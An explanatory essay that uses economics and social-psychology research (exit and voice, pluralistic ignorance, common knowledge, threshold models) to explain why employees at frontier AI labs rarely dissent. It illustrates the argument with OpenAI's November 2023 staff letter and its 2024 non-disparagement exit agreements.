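# Why employees at AI labs rarely voice dissent

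## Why people who disagree at work stay silent

The handful of companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are called frontier labs. Some of their employees have doubts about how their employers develop the technology, and occasionally one says so in an open letter, an interview or a resignation post. But current employees rarely object openly, and most of the critics the public knows by name had already left when they spoke. Economists, sociologists and psychologists were studying the same pattern in other organisations long before these companies existed, and most of the tools for understanding it come from their research.

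Dissent is disagreement with an employer's aims or conduct that a person expresses to others, so a doubt kept private is not yet dissent. Half the people in a meeting can doubt what the company is trying to do without anyone saying so. Outsiders and colleagues will probably take the silence for agreement. They are sometimes right, but a workforce full of private doubt can look exactly like one that agrees with its management, even to the people in it.

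### Leaving instead of speaking

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). A dissatisfied member of an organisation can leave, with or without saying why (exit), or stay and try to change it by objecting, internally or in public (voice). Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short guide to the book, adds that voice is often more difficult and stressful than exit. Voice is also more informative, because managers can learn from a resignation that someone was unhappy but may have to guess what about. *Models of Man and Models of Policy* also points out this weakness of exit.

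Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railways, which performed badly even though they had to compete with trucks. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, the commercial shippers, who had the most to complain about and would have complained loudest, switched to trucks. The state owned and subsidised the railways, so the lost revenue did not much trouble the managers, and nobody was left to complain. Hirschman expected the same to happen at a public school when the most demanding parents move their children to private schools. The journalist Roger Lowenstein (2025) applies the idea to politics, writing that governments such as Cuba's have tolerated some emigration because it reduces potential unrest.

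Hirschman wrote that voice is "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members leave. Suppose that 20 of 100 employees have serious doubts, 10 of those 20 leave, and the company replaces them with people who have none. The share of doubters falls from 20% to 10% although nobody has changed their mind. Those who left probably also included the people most willing to speak first. Skilled AI researchers find new jobs easily, and California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, voids nearly all contract clauses that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. By Hirschman's reasoning, this freedom to leave benefits researchers but weakens dissent inside the company.

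*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later reassessment of the book, disputes that easier exit always means weaker voice. It holds that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, and respond less when leaving is possible but difficult. Lab staff may well be in this last position, because they can easily find another job but may have to give up a great deal of money to leave.

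Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is an attachment to the organisation that delays exit. It can strengthen voice, because a person who will not leave has more reason to try to repair things, but it can also lead people to stay silent. Hirschman discussed immigrants to the United States, who had sacrificed so much to get there that they felt compelled to like it. He expected people in that position to put off admitting any qualms, then to object with unusual force when they could no longer suppress them. A researcher who gave up an academic career to join a company with a declared mission has made a similar sacrifice.

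### Fear and futility

Hirschman's scheme does not explain why someone who stays and has an objection does not raise it. The management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken addressed this question in *Organizational Silence* (2000). They argued that silence is often a feature of the whole organisation and has little to do with how timid its individual members are. In their account, employees come to share the beliefs that speaking up about problems is not worth the effort and that it is dangerous. Managers reinforce both beliefs when they dislike bad news and treat agreement as a sign that the organisation is healthy.

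Fear of retaliation and the belief that speaking up is futile need different remedies. A rule against retaliation reduces fear, but it doesn't help an employee who expects a polite hearing and no change. A company that never punished critics would probably still hear very little dissent if it never changed its decisions.

Later studies found that both fear and a sense of futility contribute to silence. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, of whom 85% recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The reason they gave most often was fear of being labelled, for example as a troublemaker or complainer; about a quarter mentioned futility. The sample is small, and people may not know their own reasons. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence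 at Work* (2021) pooled many earlier studies and found that people who thought they had more influence spoke up more often, but that how safe people felt better predicted how much they deliberately held back.

Both motives depend on how many other people object, because a manager can fire or ignore one objector more easily than two hundred. An employee deciding whether to speak therefore has to guess what colleagues think.

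### Wrong guesses about colleagues

People are bad at guessing what their peers think. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most of the others do not. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they felt with drinking habits on campus and how comfortable the average student felt. On an eleven-point scale, the students placed themselves a little above 5 and the average student at about 7. Students cannot on average be less comfortable than the average student, so many were misjudging their peers. The error can be much larger and involve more serious matters. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72% believed that most whites in their area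 did.

One source of the error is preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) for publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social or material pressure. When an employee applauds a strategy she thinks is reckless, her colleagues' guesses about what others think become less accurate. Kuran used the idea to explain why the communist governments of eastern Europe looked stable until shortly before they fell. Pluralistic ignorance can also arise when people merely avoid a subject, because each person can then assume that the others are content.

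*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) used a field experiment in Saudi Arabia to test what happens when someone corrects people's mistaken beliefs about what others think. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of about 30 from the same area, so the average man knew 15 of the 29 others in his group. The men answered questions anonymously on their phones, and 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man also guessed how many of the others had agreed, with a gift card for the closest guess, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

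The researchers then showed a random half of the men a chart of their own group's actual answers. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had not seen the chart, 23% chose the service. The share was 9 percentage points higher among men who had seen it, and the whole increase came from those who had underestimated the others. The researchers telephoned three to five months later and reached about three-quarters of the sample. About 16% of the wives of men who had seen the chart had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives, and 6% had interviewed for one, compared with 1%. The husbands reported these figures, and the sample was too small to show whether more of the women found work.

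To check whether the men were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national online survey of about 1,500 men. They asked half of them only how many statements on a list they agreed with, which hides the answer to any single one. Support was 80% by this method and 82% when men were asked directly. Men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives judged others' opinions nearly accurately, while those who rarely discussed it were far off. This matters for workplaces, where people may not mention an awkward subject for years.

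It is less clear how widely the result applies. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimate but found markedly different patterns on questions about how mothers' work affects the family. So people may misjudge their peers on one question but not on a related one. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Shaping gender norms* suggests that employers experiment with how they report staff surveys, but notes that nobody yet knows whether the Saudi result would hold elsewhere.

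Another difference is that each Saudi man could act alone. Once he learned that his neighbours would not think less of him, he could sign the form, whether or not they had seen the chart too. An employee who will object only if colleagues join in also needs to know that those colleagues have learned how many others agree.

### Knowing what the others know

Chwe calls situations like this coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part only if others do. His book is about what people have to know before they can solve one. An employee may privately believe that the company is moving too fast. This doubt becomes mutual knowledge when each employee knows that most of the staff share it, and common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows this, and so on without end.

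An example from Chwe shows how the extra layers of knowledge affect what people do. Two colleagues are at opposite ends of a crowded bus when an acquaintance on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only with the other. If one of them hears the shout but cannot tell whether the other did, he stays on the bus. If he sees her look up but is unsure whether she saw him notice, he still stays, because she may stay if she thinks he missed the shout. Eye contact would remove all these doubts at once, because each would see the other looking back.

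Authorities can exploit the gap between mutual and common knowledge. When the Egyptian government tried to raise the price of bread in 1977, major riots broke out. Afterwards, Chwe recounts, it gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Anyone could notice the smaller loaves, but nobody could be sure how many others had noticed, and there was no single event for people to react to. A company that loosened a promise one clause at a time would put its staff in a similar position.

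The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* explains that even if every student in a class already knows the instructor will be late, this becomes common knowledge only when someone announces it to the whole room. Similarly, an email that lists its recipients lets each of them see who else has been told, while a blind copy delivers the same message without showing this.

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and his colleagues measured how people's knowledge of what others know affects their willingness to take a risk that depends on someone else. Participants imagined that they were bakers. They could make dinner rolls for a small, safe profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit if the butcher made hot dogs that day. The butcher would do so only if the price was high. The Association for Psychological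 Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports that about 10% took the risk when only the baker heard that the price was high, just under half did when both knew but at least one was unsure how much the other knew, and about 90% did when a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

People treat a public event as a shortcut to common knowledge instead of working through endless layers of "she knows that he knows." In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026), participants watched short videos in which two people learned of the same event, then judged whether a very deep chain of such layers would be justified. The chain seemed justified to 89.5% of participants when the two people had witnessed the event in plain view of each other. When each had seen it from hiding, 17.5% still saw common knowledge,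 although none existed.

All this assumes that employees would want to speak if enough others did, but they might not. Chwe separates coordination problems from free-rider problems, in which a person would always prefer to let others do the work. An employee who hopes colleagues will object, but would stay quiet however many did, is a free rider, and learning more about their opinions will not lead him to speak.

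### How one person can change the outcome

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person will. He used riots as his main illustration but meant the model for any yes-or-no choice whose advantages and disadvantages depend on how many people make it, including whether to strike. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it, because they have more to lose if few others strike.

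In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, so the person with threshold 1 joins in. Two people have now acted, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

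If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end after the first person broke a window, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to act. A reporter would describe the first crowd as a mob and the second as law-abiding people with one troublemaker among them, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share that has acted by time t. By the next step, everyone whose threshold is r(t) or lower will have acted, so r(t+1) = F[r(t)]. The process stops when F(r) = r. The outcome can jump suddenly even when thresholds aren't evenly spaced from 0 to 99. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation was small, at most about six people ended up acting. When it passed roughly 12.2, the number jumped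 to nearly 100, even though the average hadn't changed.

Chance alone can have the same effect. In about 37% of crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody acts. In another 14%, one person acts and nobody follows. Two labs whose staff held identical opinions could therefore have a mass protest at one and silence at the other. The model also strengthens Hirschman's point. If the person with threshold 0 resigns before the others have seen her act, the remaining 99 stay quiet, including those who needed only one or two others to act first.

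Granovetter assumed that people know how many others have acted, but staff deciding whether to object must often guess how many others would. In a later model by Chwe, described in course slides from the University of Illinois, each person knows only the thresholds of the people who talk to her.

In a hypothetical company of 100 people, 60 have doubts, and each of them would speak if at least 30 others did. The other 40 would never speak. Each doubter guesses that only 10 colleagues would speak, so all 60 stay silent, and their silence gives nobody a reason to raise the guess. If all 60 spoke, each would have 59 others speaking with them, nearly twice the number they need.

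Suppose the company runs a poll and sends the result to each employee privately, without saying that the others received it too. One of the doubters, Ana, now knows that 59 colleagues share her doubts and have the same threshold for speaking. She needs 30 of them to speak too, and each of them will speak only if he expects 30 others to. As far as Ana can tell, they still think there are only 10 doubters, so she expects them to stay silent and stays silent herself. All 60 can reason this way even though each knows the correct figure. A second private message, telling each person that everyone got the first, only moves the problem up a level, because Ana cannot tell whether the others received the second message.

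If the company announces the same poll result to the whole staff in one room, Ana knows that her colleagues have heard it and that they know she has. She can now reasonably expect others to speak up with her. But if all sixty still expect silence, staying silent remains the safe choice for each of them. A letter that stays unpublished until 31 people have signed it removes the risk of speaking up alone, because each name appears with at least 30 others. Open letters can also serve as the published poll by showing how many people agree, as in the Pentagon dispute at Google and OpenAI in 2026 and the Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026.

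Real people are less strict than Ana, so a private result would probably help somewhat. Just under half of Pinker's bakers took the risk when they had shared knowledge. If the same share of the sixty spoke up, that would be just under 30 people, fewer than they wanted alongside them. The comparison is rough, since the bakers had one partner to worry about and no job to lose.

### Pay and contracts

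How readily people voice disagreement depends partly on what they stand to lose, which at a frontier lab can be a great deal. Much of the pay comes as equity, meaning shares or similar units in the company. Employees usually earn it in instalments over several years, a process called vesting, and normally forfeit the unvested part if they quit or lose the job. An employee with two years of vesting left therefore risks losing that equity in any dispute that might end in dismissal.

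Employees can't always sell vested shares when they want to. Staff at Google and Meta can sell theirs on the stock market, but OpenAI and Anthropic grew as private companies, and their employees have had to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy shares from staff. The company has considerable influence over when a sale happens and who can take part. An employee who plans to speak out therefore has a reason to wait until after the next sale, and may then have the same reason to wait for another. Equity also gives employees a financial reason to want their colleagues to stay quiet, since a public accusation that lowers the company's value also lowers the value of everyone's shares.

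Contracts can also keep employees silent. A confidentiality agreement forbids staff to disclose the company's private information. Every technology company has ordinary reasons for one, but a broad agreement can leave employees unsure what they may say about risks. A non-disparagement clause goes further and forbids any criticism of the company, even if it uses only public information. Employers commonly ask departing staff to sign one in exchange for severance pay. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in May 2024, departing employees instead risked losing equity they had already earned.

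### Competing explanations

At least five explanations could account for why employees at AI labs rarely voice dissent. They can all be true at once, and each would leave different evidence.

If employees stay silent mainly because speaking up could hurt them personally, dissent should come from those with the least to lose, such as people who have left, people who can stay anonymous and people the company would find hard to replace. Dissent should also increase with legal protection and decrease after a visible dismissal. If employees stay silent because they misjudge what their colleagues think, dissent should grow suddenly and unexpectedly. Once someone publishes a count of those who disagree, large numbers of people who had said nothing for years should join within days, even if their pay and legal position haven't changed.

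Dissent can also cost employees money. They have less to lose once their shares have vested or been sold, so objections should cluster after those dates. Money could also make dissent easier, since an employee who has sold enough shares never to need another salary can afford to be sacked.

A possibility more flattering to the companies is that staff stay silent in public because they object internally and get results. This is hard to check from outside, because a successful private objection leaves no public record. But if so, some decisions should have changed after staff complained, and people who later leave should be able to describe them.

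The last and simplest explanation is that most employees agree with what their company is doing. They chose to work there, and many believe that careful people should build this technology before careless ones do. If so, even an anonymous survey would find few doubters, and publishing the result would not prompt others to speak up. But agreement is hard to separate from the other causes. Each critic who resigns raises the average level of agreement among those who stay, and employees who own a lot of shares have a strong incentive to find the company's reasoning persuasive. Researchers who found broad agreement would still need to find out how many of the people who disagreed had already left.

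## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees defended him by signing a letter that told the directors to resign. Most signed within a single day. Lab staff can clearly organise against the people in charge, but that week their managers were on their side and the value of their shares depended on Altman's return.

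OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT, and the directors had to put OpenAI's mission, making advanced AI benefit everyone, before investors' interests. The six directors were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

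### Five days

The dismissal started with dissent that senior employees kept very private. In May 2026, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. He said that in the year before the dismissal he began compiling evidence of what he saw as Altman's dishonesty, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). The journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz obtained his memos for a New Yorker investigation. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of these and other staff memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

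Farrow and Marantz reported that Sutskever and like-minded colleagues compiled about 70 pages of workplace messages and personnel documents, some of the material supplied by Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Some pages were photographs taken with a phone, apparently to avoid leaving a record on company devices. Sutskever sent the final memos to his fellow directors as disappearing messages. "He was terrified," one director recalled. If a co-founder with a seat on the board thought he had to work this secretly, ordinary employees with similar complaints had little chance of finding out that anyone shared them.

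The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November and made Murati interim chief executive. The directors said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, heard the news only moments before the announcement. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman. He resigned the same day, and three senior researchers followed him.

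The directors did not give the staff a fuller explanation. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and threatened that the executive team would otherwise quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the journalist Keach Hagey. On Saturday night most employees, including Murati, publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman, in what the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis called "the night of a hundred hearts". The same night the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a memo that OpenAI was "optimistic" about getting the two men back (Fortune, 2023).

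Altman and Brockman negotiated unsuccessfully at the company's offices on Sunday. That night Sutskever told the staff that Altman would definitely not return as chief executive, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group.

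The staff letter began circulating on Monday 20 November. Its signers objected above all to how the directors had acted, writing that the process had "jeopardized all this work" (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). They wanted the board to appoint new independent directors, reinstate Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and then resign in full. Otherwise they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which they said had assured them it had jobs for everyone (Fox Business, *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*).

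About 500 people had signed the letter when journalists first reported it, and the technology journalist Kara Swisher put the number at 505. By Monday afternoon it had passed 700, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). Maginative then reported 737, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives 747 of 770 staff, or 97%, by the end of the day. The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to its report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

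Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal. The other three directors did not agree to let Altman return until late on Tuesday. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined the board. Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct and did not immediately regain his seat.

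### The share sale

The dismissal came a few weeks before OpenAI's employees expected to sell some of their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion. The offer was in its final stages when the board acted, according to *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, by Clark, Holmes and Victor. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, by Heeter and Clark, reported that the buyers planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and conceivably more, from employees and other investors. If the 770 employees had sold the whole billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. Former employees and other investors also wanted to sell, so the real average may have been well below that.

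Equity made up a large part of these employees' pay. Citing interviews by Business Insider, Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* reports that base salaries typically started at $300,000 and equity packages were worth $2 million over four years, or $500,000 a year.

The sale was in doubt almost at once. By Saturday three former employees who had planned to take part no longer expected it to happen, or expected a lower price, according to an excerpt of The Information's report in The Loadstar. On Monday Shontell (2023), the editor of Fortune, wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. The buyers had not yet sent any money. Farrow and Marantz reported that Thrive had suspended its planned investment within hours of the dismissal and had suggested that employees would get their payouts only if Altman came back.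 The sale resumed after his reinstatement.

Even an employee who thought Altman a poor chief executive therefore had a good reason to sign. Suppose she held shares worth $1 million at the tender price. If Altman returned, she could sell some of them within weeks. If he stayed away and her colleagues followed him to Microsoft, the shares would be worth very little, whether or not she had signed. Signing made his return slightly more likely and committed her to nothing, because she said only that she "may" resign. Each signature also made it easier to believe that OpenAI would collapse without him, which gave those who had not signed a stronger reason to do so, as in Granovetter's threshold model.

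### How investors could press the board

Microsoft and the venture capital firms could not dismiss the directors, who had no duty to make money for them. But they could put pressure on the board by changing what the staff stood to gain or lose, because the board could not run the company without its researchers. Thrive's condition made it expensive for employees to stay at an OpenAI without Altman. Microsoft's offer made leaving look easy. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees angered by plans to hire OpenAI staff* reported that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had publicly confirmed that the promised positions existed.

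This could work without anyone instructing an employee to sign, but there was some coordination. Shontell wrote that, as she understood it, one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter, but she did not name the firm or her source. Farrow and Marantz saw text messages in which Altman and Nadella worked on a statement together. According to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report based on one in Forbes, Murati feared that researchers would leave for rival labs, and testified that rallying staff around Microsoft and Salesforce was a key part of her plan to hold the company together. In an X post reproduced by Fortune (2023), the investor Vinod Khosla praised Sutskever for speaking about his regret and wished that the rest of the board would move on as well.

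The investors did not all want the same thing. Nadella's decision to hire Altman was bad news for the venture capital firms, Shontell explained. They might have funded a new company started by Altman and Brockman, but they could not buy a stake in a research group inside Microsoft, and their existing investment in OpenAI could become worthless. On Monday they were still trying to get Altman reinstated, and Microsoft had signalled that it would not oppose this, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Microsoft also stood to lose part of its own investment if OpenAI's staff left. Nadella later testified that nobody had ever given him a clear reason for Altman's dismissal and called the episode "amateur city", Observer reported.

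The threat to leave may have been largely a bluff. One former employee told Business Insider that it was, and a current employee said no one wanted to work at Microsoft, which this person considered the slowest of the big companies. Microsoft had promised to match employees' pay, but only verbally, and another employee doubted it would compensate anyone for lost equity. In Hirschman's terms, the staff threatened exit to make their voice more effective, and the board gave in before anyone learned how many would have left.

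### Support and pressure

Altman's supporters took the near-unanimous letter at face value. "Everyone at @OpenAI is united," wrote Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed it.

There is good evidence that much of the support was real. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on Friday, before there was a letter to sign, and dozens of others announced their resignations after the board appointed Shear. The anger is also understandable, because the directors had removed the head of a very successful company without telling its employees why. Staff could hardly be expected to support a case against Altman that they had never heard.

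But people could sign the letter without trusting Altman. Murati testified that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos". She still wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. She also blamed the directors' handling of the dismissal for "complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. Sutskever similarly told the court that he changed sides because he felt the company "would be destroyed" otherwise, and called his reversal a "Hail Mary".

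Murati and Sutskever had helped document Altman's alleged faults, but both signed the letter because they preferred his return to the end of OpenAI. Other signers may have had the same reason, so the letter is much better evidence that employees wanted to save the company than that they had confidence in its chief executive. Employees also could not use the letter to say that the board was right about Altman but had handled the matter badly.

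The growing list put pressure on employees who hesitated to sign. An employee who had not signed was one of 265 when the list had 505 names, but one of only 23 when it had 747. Senior executives had signed, and if Altman came back, he would be able to find out who had not asked for his return. Signers had less to worry about if he stayed away, because the board could hardly punish 700 people and keep the company running.

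Farrow and Marantz reported that colleagues called and messaged some of those who hesitated, imploring them to sign. Several employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressured, and one said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, also described pressure to sign. He refused, although he agreed that the board should resign.

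This evidence doesn't show how many people signed against their own judgement, which Kuran would call preference falsification. Business Insider's interviewees were anonymous, and Toner, who had lost her board seat, had an interest in believing that the staff had not freely rejected her decision.

Readers of an online forum looked for signs of hidden disagreement in the list of signatories. One OpenAI paper they checked was on automated interpretability, which uses one language model to explain the inner workings of another. The paper had ten authors, one of whom had left the company. Only five of the other nine had signed, at a time when about 700 of the 770 employees had. If each of the nine had signed independently with probability 0.9, five or fewer would have signed about 0.8% of the time.

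This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the readers picked this group after the names were out, and anyone who checks enough groups will find an odd one. If the whole staff were divided into 85 teams of nine, there would be about an even chance that at least one team had five or fewer signatures by luck alone. People who work together also influence one another, which makes such clusters more likely. Some of the four may have signed later that day or been on holiday.

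Nobody ran an anonymous poll, so it remains uncertain how many employees signed out of support and how many under pressure. The first count of signatures, about two-thirds of the staff, is probably a better guide to opinion than the last, because early on employees had less reason to fear standing out if they didn't sign. Most employees therefore probably did want Altman back, whether out of loyalty or to protect their shares. The later rise to 97% is much weaker evidence of support, since the last people to sign were under the most pressure.

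The board's secrecy also made it harder for doubters to find one another. Altman's supporters could see from a public list how many colleagues agreed with them. Employees who shared Sutskever's doubts had no comparable way to find out, because the evidence against Altman had gone to a few directors in disappearing messages.

### What happened to Altman's opponents

By the end of 2024 most of the people who had acted against Altman were gone. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats as part of the settlement. Sutskever left in May 2024 and Murati later that year. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the investigation by the law firm WilmerHale had found that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI did not release a written report, although many employees had expected one.

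Farrow and Marantz also reported that while Murati was interim chief executive, Altman told her his allies were "going all out" and "finding bad things" to damage her reputation and that of others who had opposed him. Their source was a person with knowledge of the conversation, which Altman told them he did not recall. He attributed the criticism of him to his tendency to avoid conflict, especially early in his career. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer questioned Altman in May 2026 about former directors' accusations of dishonesty, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of the accusations.

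Sutskever and Murati did not suffer financially. Both founded AI companies that investors valued at billions of dollars, and Sutskever kept OpenAI shares that he valued at about $7 billion in 2026. An engineer with two years of vesting left could not expect anything similar. She had seen Altman prevail within five days over the chief scientist and a board with the legal power to dismiss him. Altman was running the company again, and anyone with the letter and a staff directory could identify the 23 people who had not signed.

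## OpenAI's exit agreements, revealed in May 2024

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the company's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, had resigned that week. Sutskever left a friendly message, while Leike at first wrote only "I resigned" and took several days to explain that he thought safety had lost out to new products. Outsiders had been wondering why so few people who left OpenAI would explain their departures, and the agreement was part of the reason.

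### What a departing employee received

OpenAI's equity consisted of units that entitled the holder to a share of future profits. Staff tended to assume that vested units were theirs to keep, like salary already paid. But the documents governing the units required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past disputes, so a new employee who noticed the condition had little reason to worry about it.

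The release that people received on leaving went much further. It included a non-disparagement clause with no end date. Signers also promised to keep the agreement itself secret "now and forever" and accepted liability for any damages OpenAI suffered if they broke its terms, according to excerpts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong.

In two cases that Vox reviewed for Piper's second article, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the terms of the equity units allowed 60. One employee asked for another week, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity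 "egregious and unusual".

After one former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat, warning him that he would be ineligible for future tender offers. Someone shut out of those sales might be unable to sell their units for years, so the company could make a person's equity almost worthless without cancelling any of it.

The governing documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part in a sale. They also let it reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. Even an employee with no plans to leave could therefore have lost all her vested equity if her criticism led to dismissal.

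### How the secrecy misled people

The agreement also made it harder to interpret the silence of people who had left. Suppose that 100 people leave a company and 40 of them have serious criticisms of it. If they are free to talk and half of the critics do, 20 people speak and 80 stay silent. Twenty of those 80 are critics, so the chance that a silent former employee is a critic is 25%, down from 40%. If all 100 have signed a lifelong promise not to criticize the company and keep it, the chance stays at 40%, and an outsider learns nothing from any one person's silence.

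That estimate depends on knowing about the promise. Someone who doesn't know about it sees 100 people leave without a single complaint, and may well conclude that almost none of them had one. OpenAI's ban on revealing the agreement kept most people from knowing about the promise, including many of its own staff. Colleagues who resign are more likely than most to have doubts, so an employee who heard no criticism from them could easily think her own doubts were unusual.

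*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements. It named several former employees who had gone on to evaluate AI systems or advise governments on them, and asked whether they were free to criticise OpenAI. A few replied that they had never signed and were taken off the list; they had come under suspicion only because the agreements were secret. The post asked everyone who was free to speak to say so, because each statement would make the others' silence more informative.

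Few former employees spoke publicly at first. One explained that OpenAI's email had released him from the non-disparagement clause but not from the duty to keep the agreement secret. He thought announcing his release would reveal the agreement, so he asked the company for permission first.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than people. He refused to sign the exit agreement, and TIME reported that his refusal put about $2 million in equity at risk. He wrote online that the equity would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the rest of the family's net worth was at most about $350,000.

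Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company later. He did not yet know what he would want to say, was "a bit scared of media attention" and wasn't sure the sacrifice was worth it. Refusing to sign did not leave him entirely free to speak, because he was still bound by the promise of confidentiality he had made when he joined OpenAI.

A simple calculation suggests why most people would sign. Let V be the value of an employee's vested equity, and p the chance that the company will cancel it or make it unsellable if she refuses. Let q be the chance that her criticism will lead to an important change, and B what that change would be worth to her in dollars. By this calculation, she should refuse only if q × B is greater than p × V.

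If an employee is certain to lose $2 million by speaking out and thinks her criticism has a 1% chance of success, the change she wants has to be worth more than $200 million to justify the risk. If she suspects a bluff and puts the chance of losing the money at 10%, the change still has to be worth more than $20 million. Almost all of the benefit would go to strangers, while her own family would bear the loss. She could think the change would be worth billions to the world and still sign, hoping that someone else will take the risk. An employee who thinks AI could kill everyone may value the change highly enough to refuse, but she has to be willing to lose the money herself.

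Some forum readers wondered whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by signing and donating the money. One replied that a secret promise never to criticise a leading lab should disqualify a person from senior positions in AI safety, especially in policy. OpenAI backed down a few weeks after Kokotajlo resigned, so he probably kept his equity. He later became a prominent critic of the industry.

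### What OpenAI said and what its executives had signed

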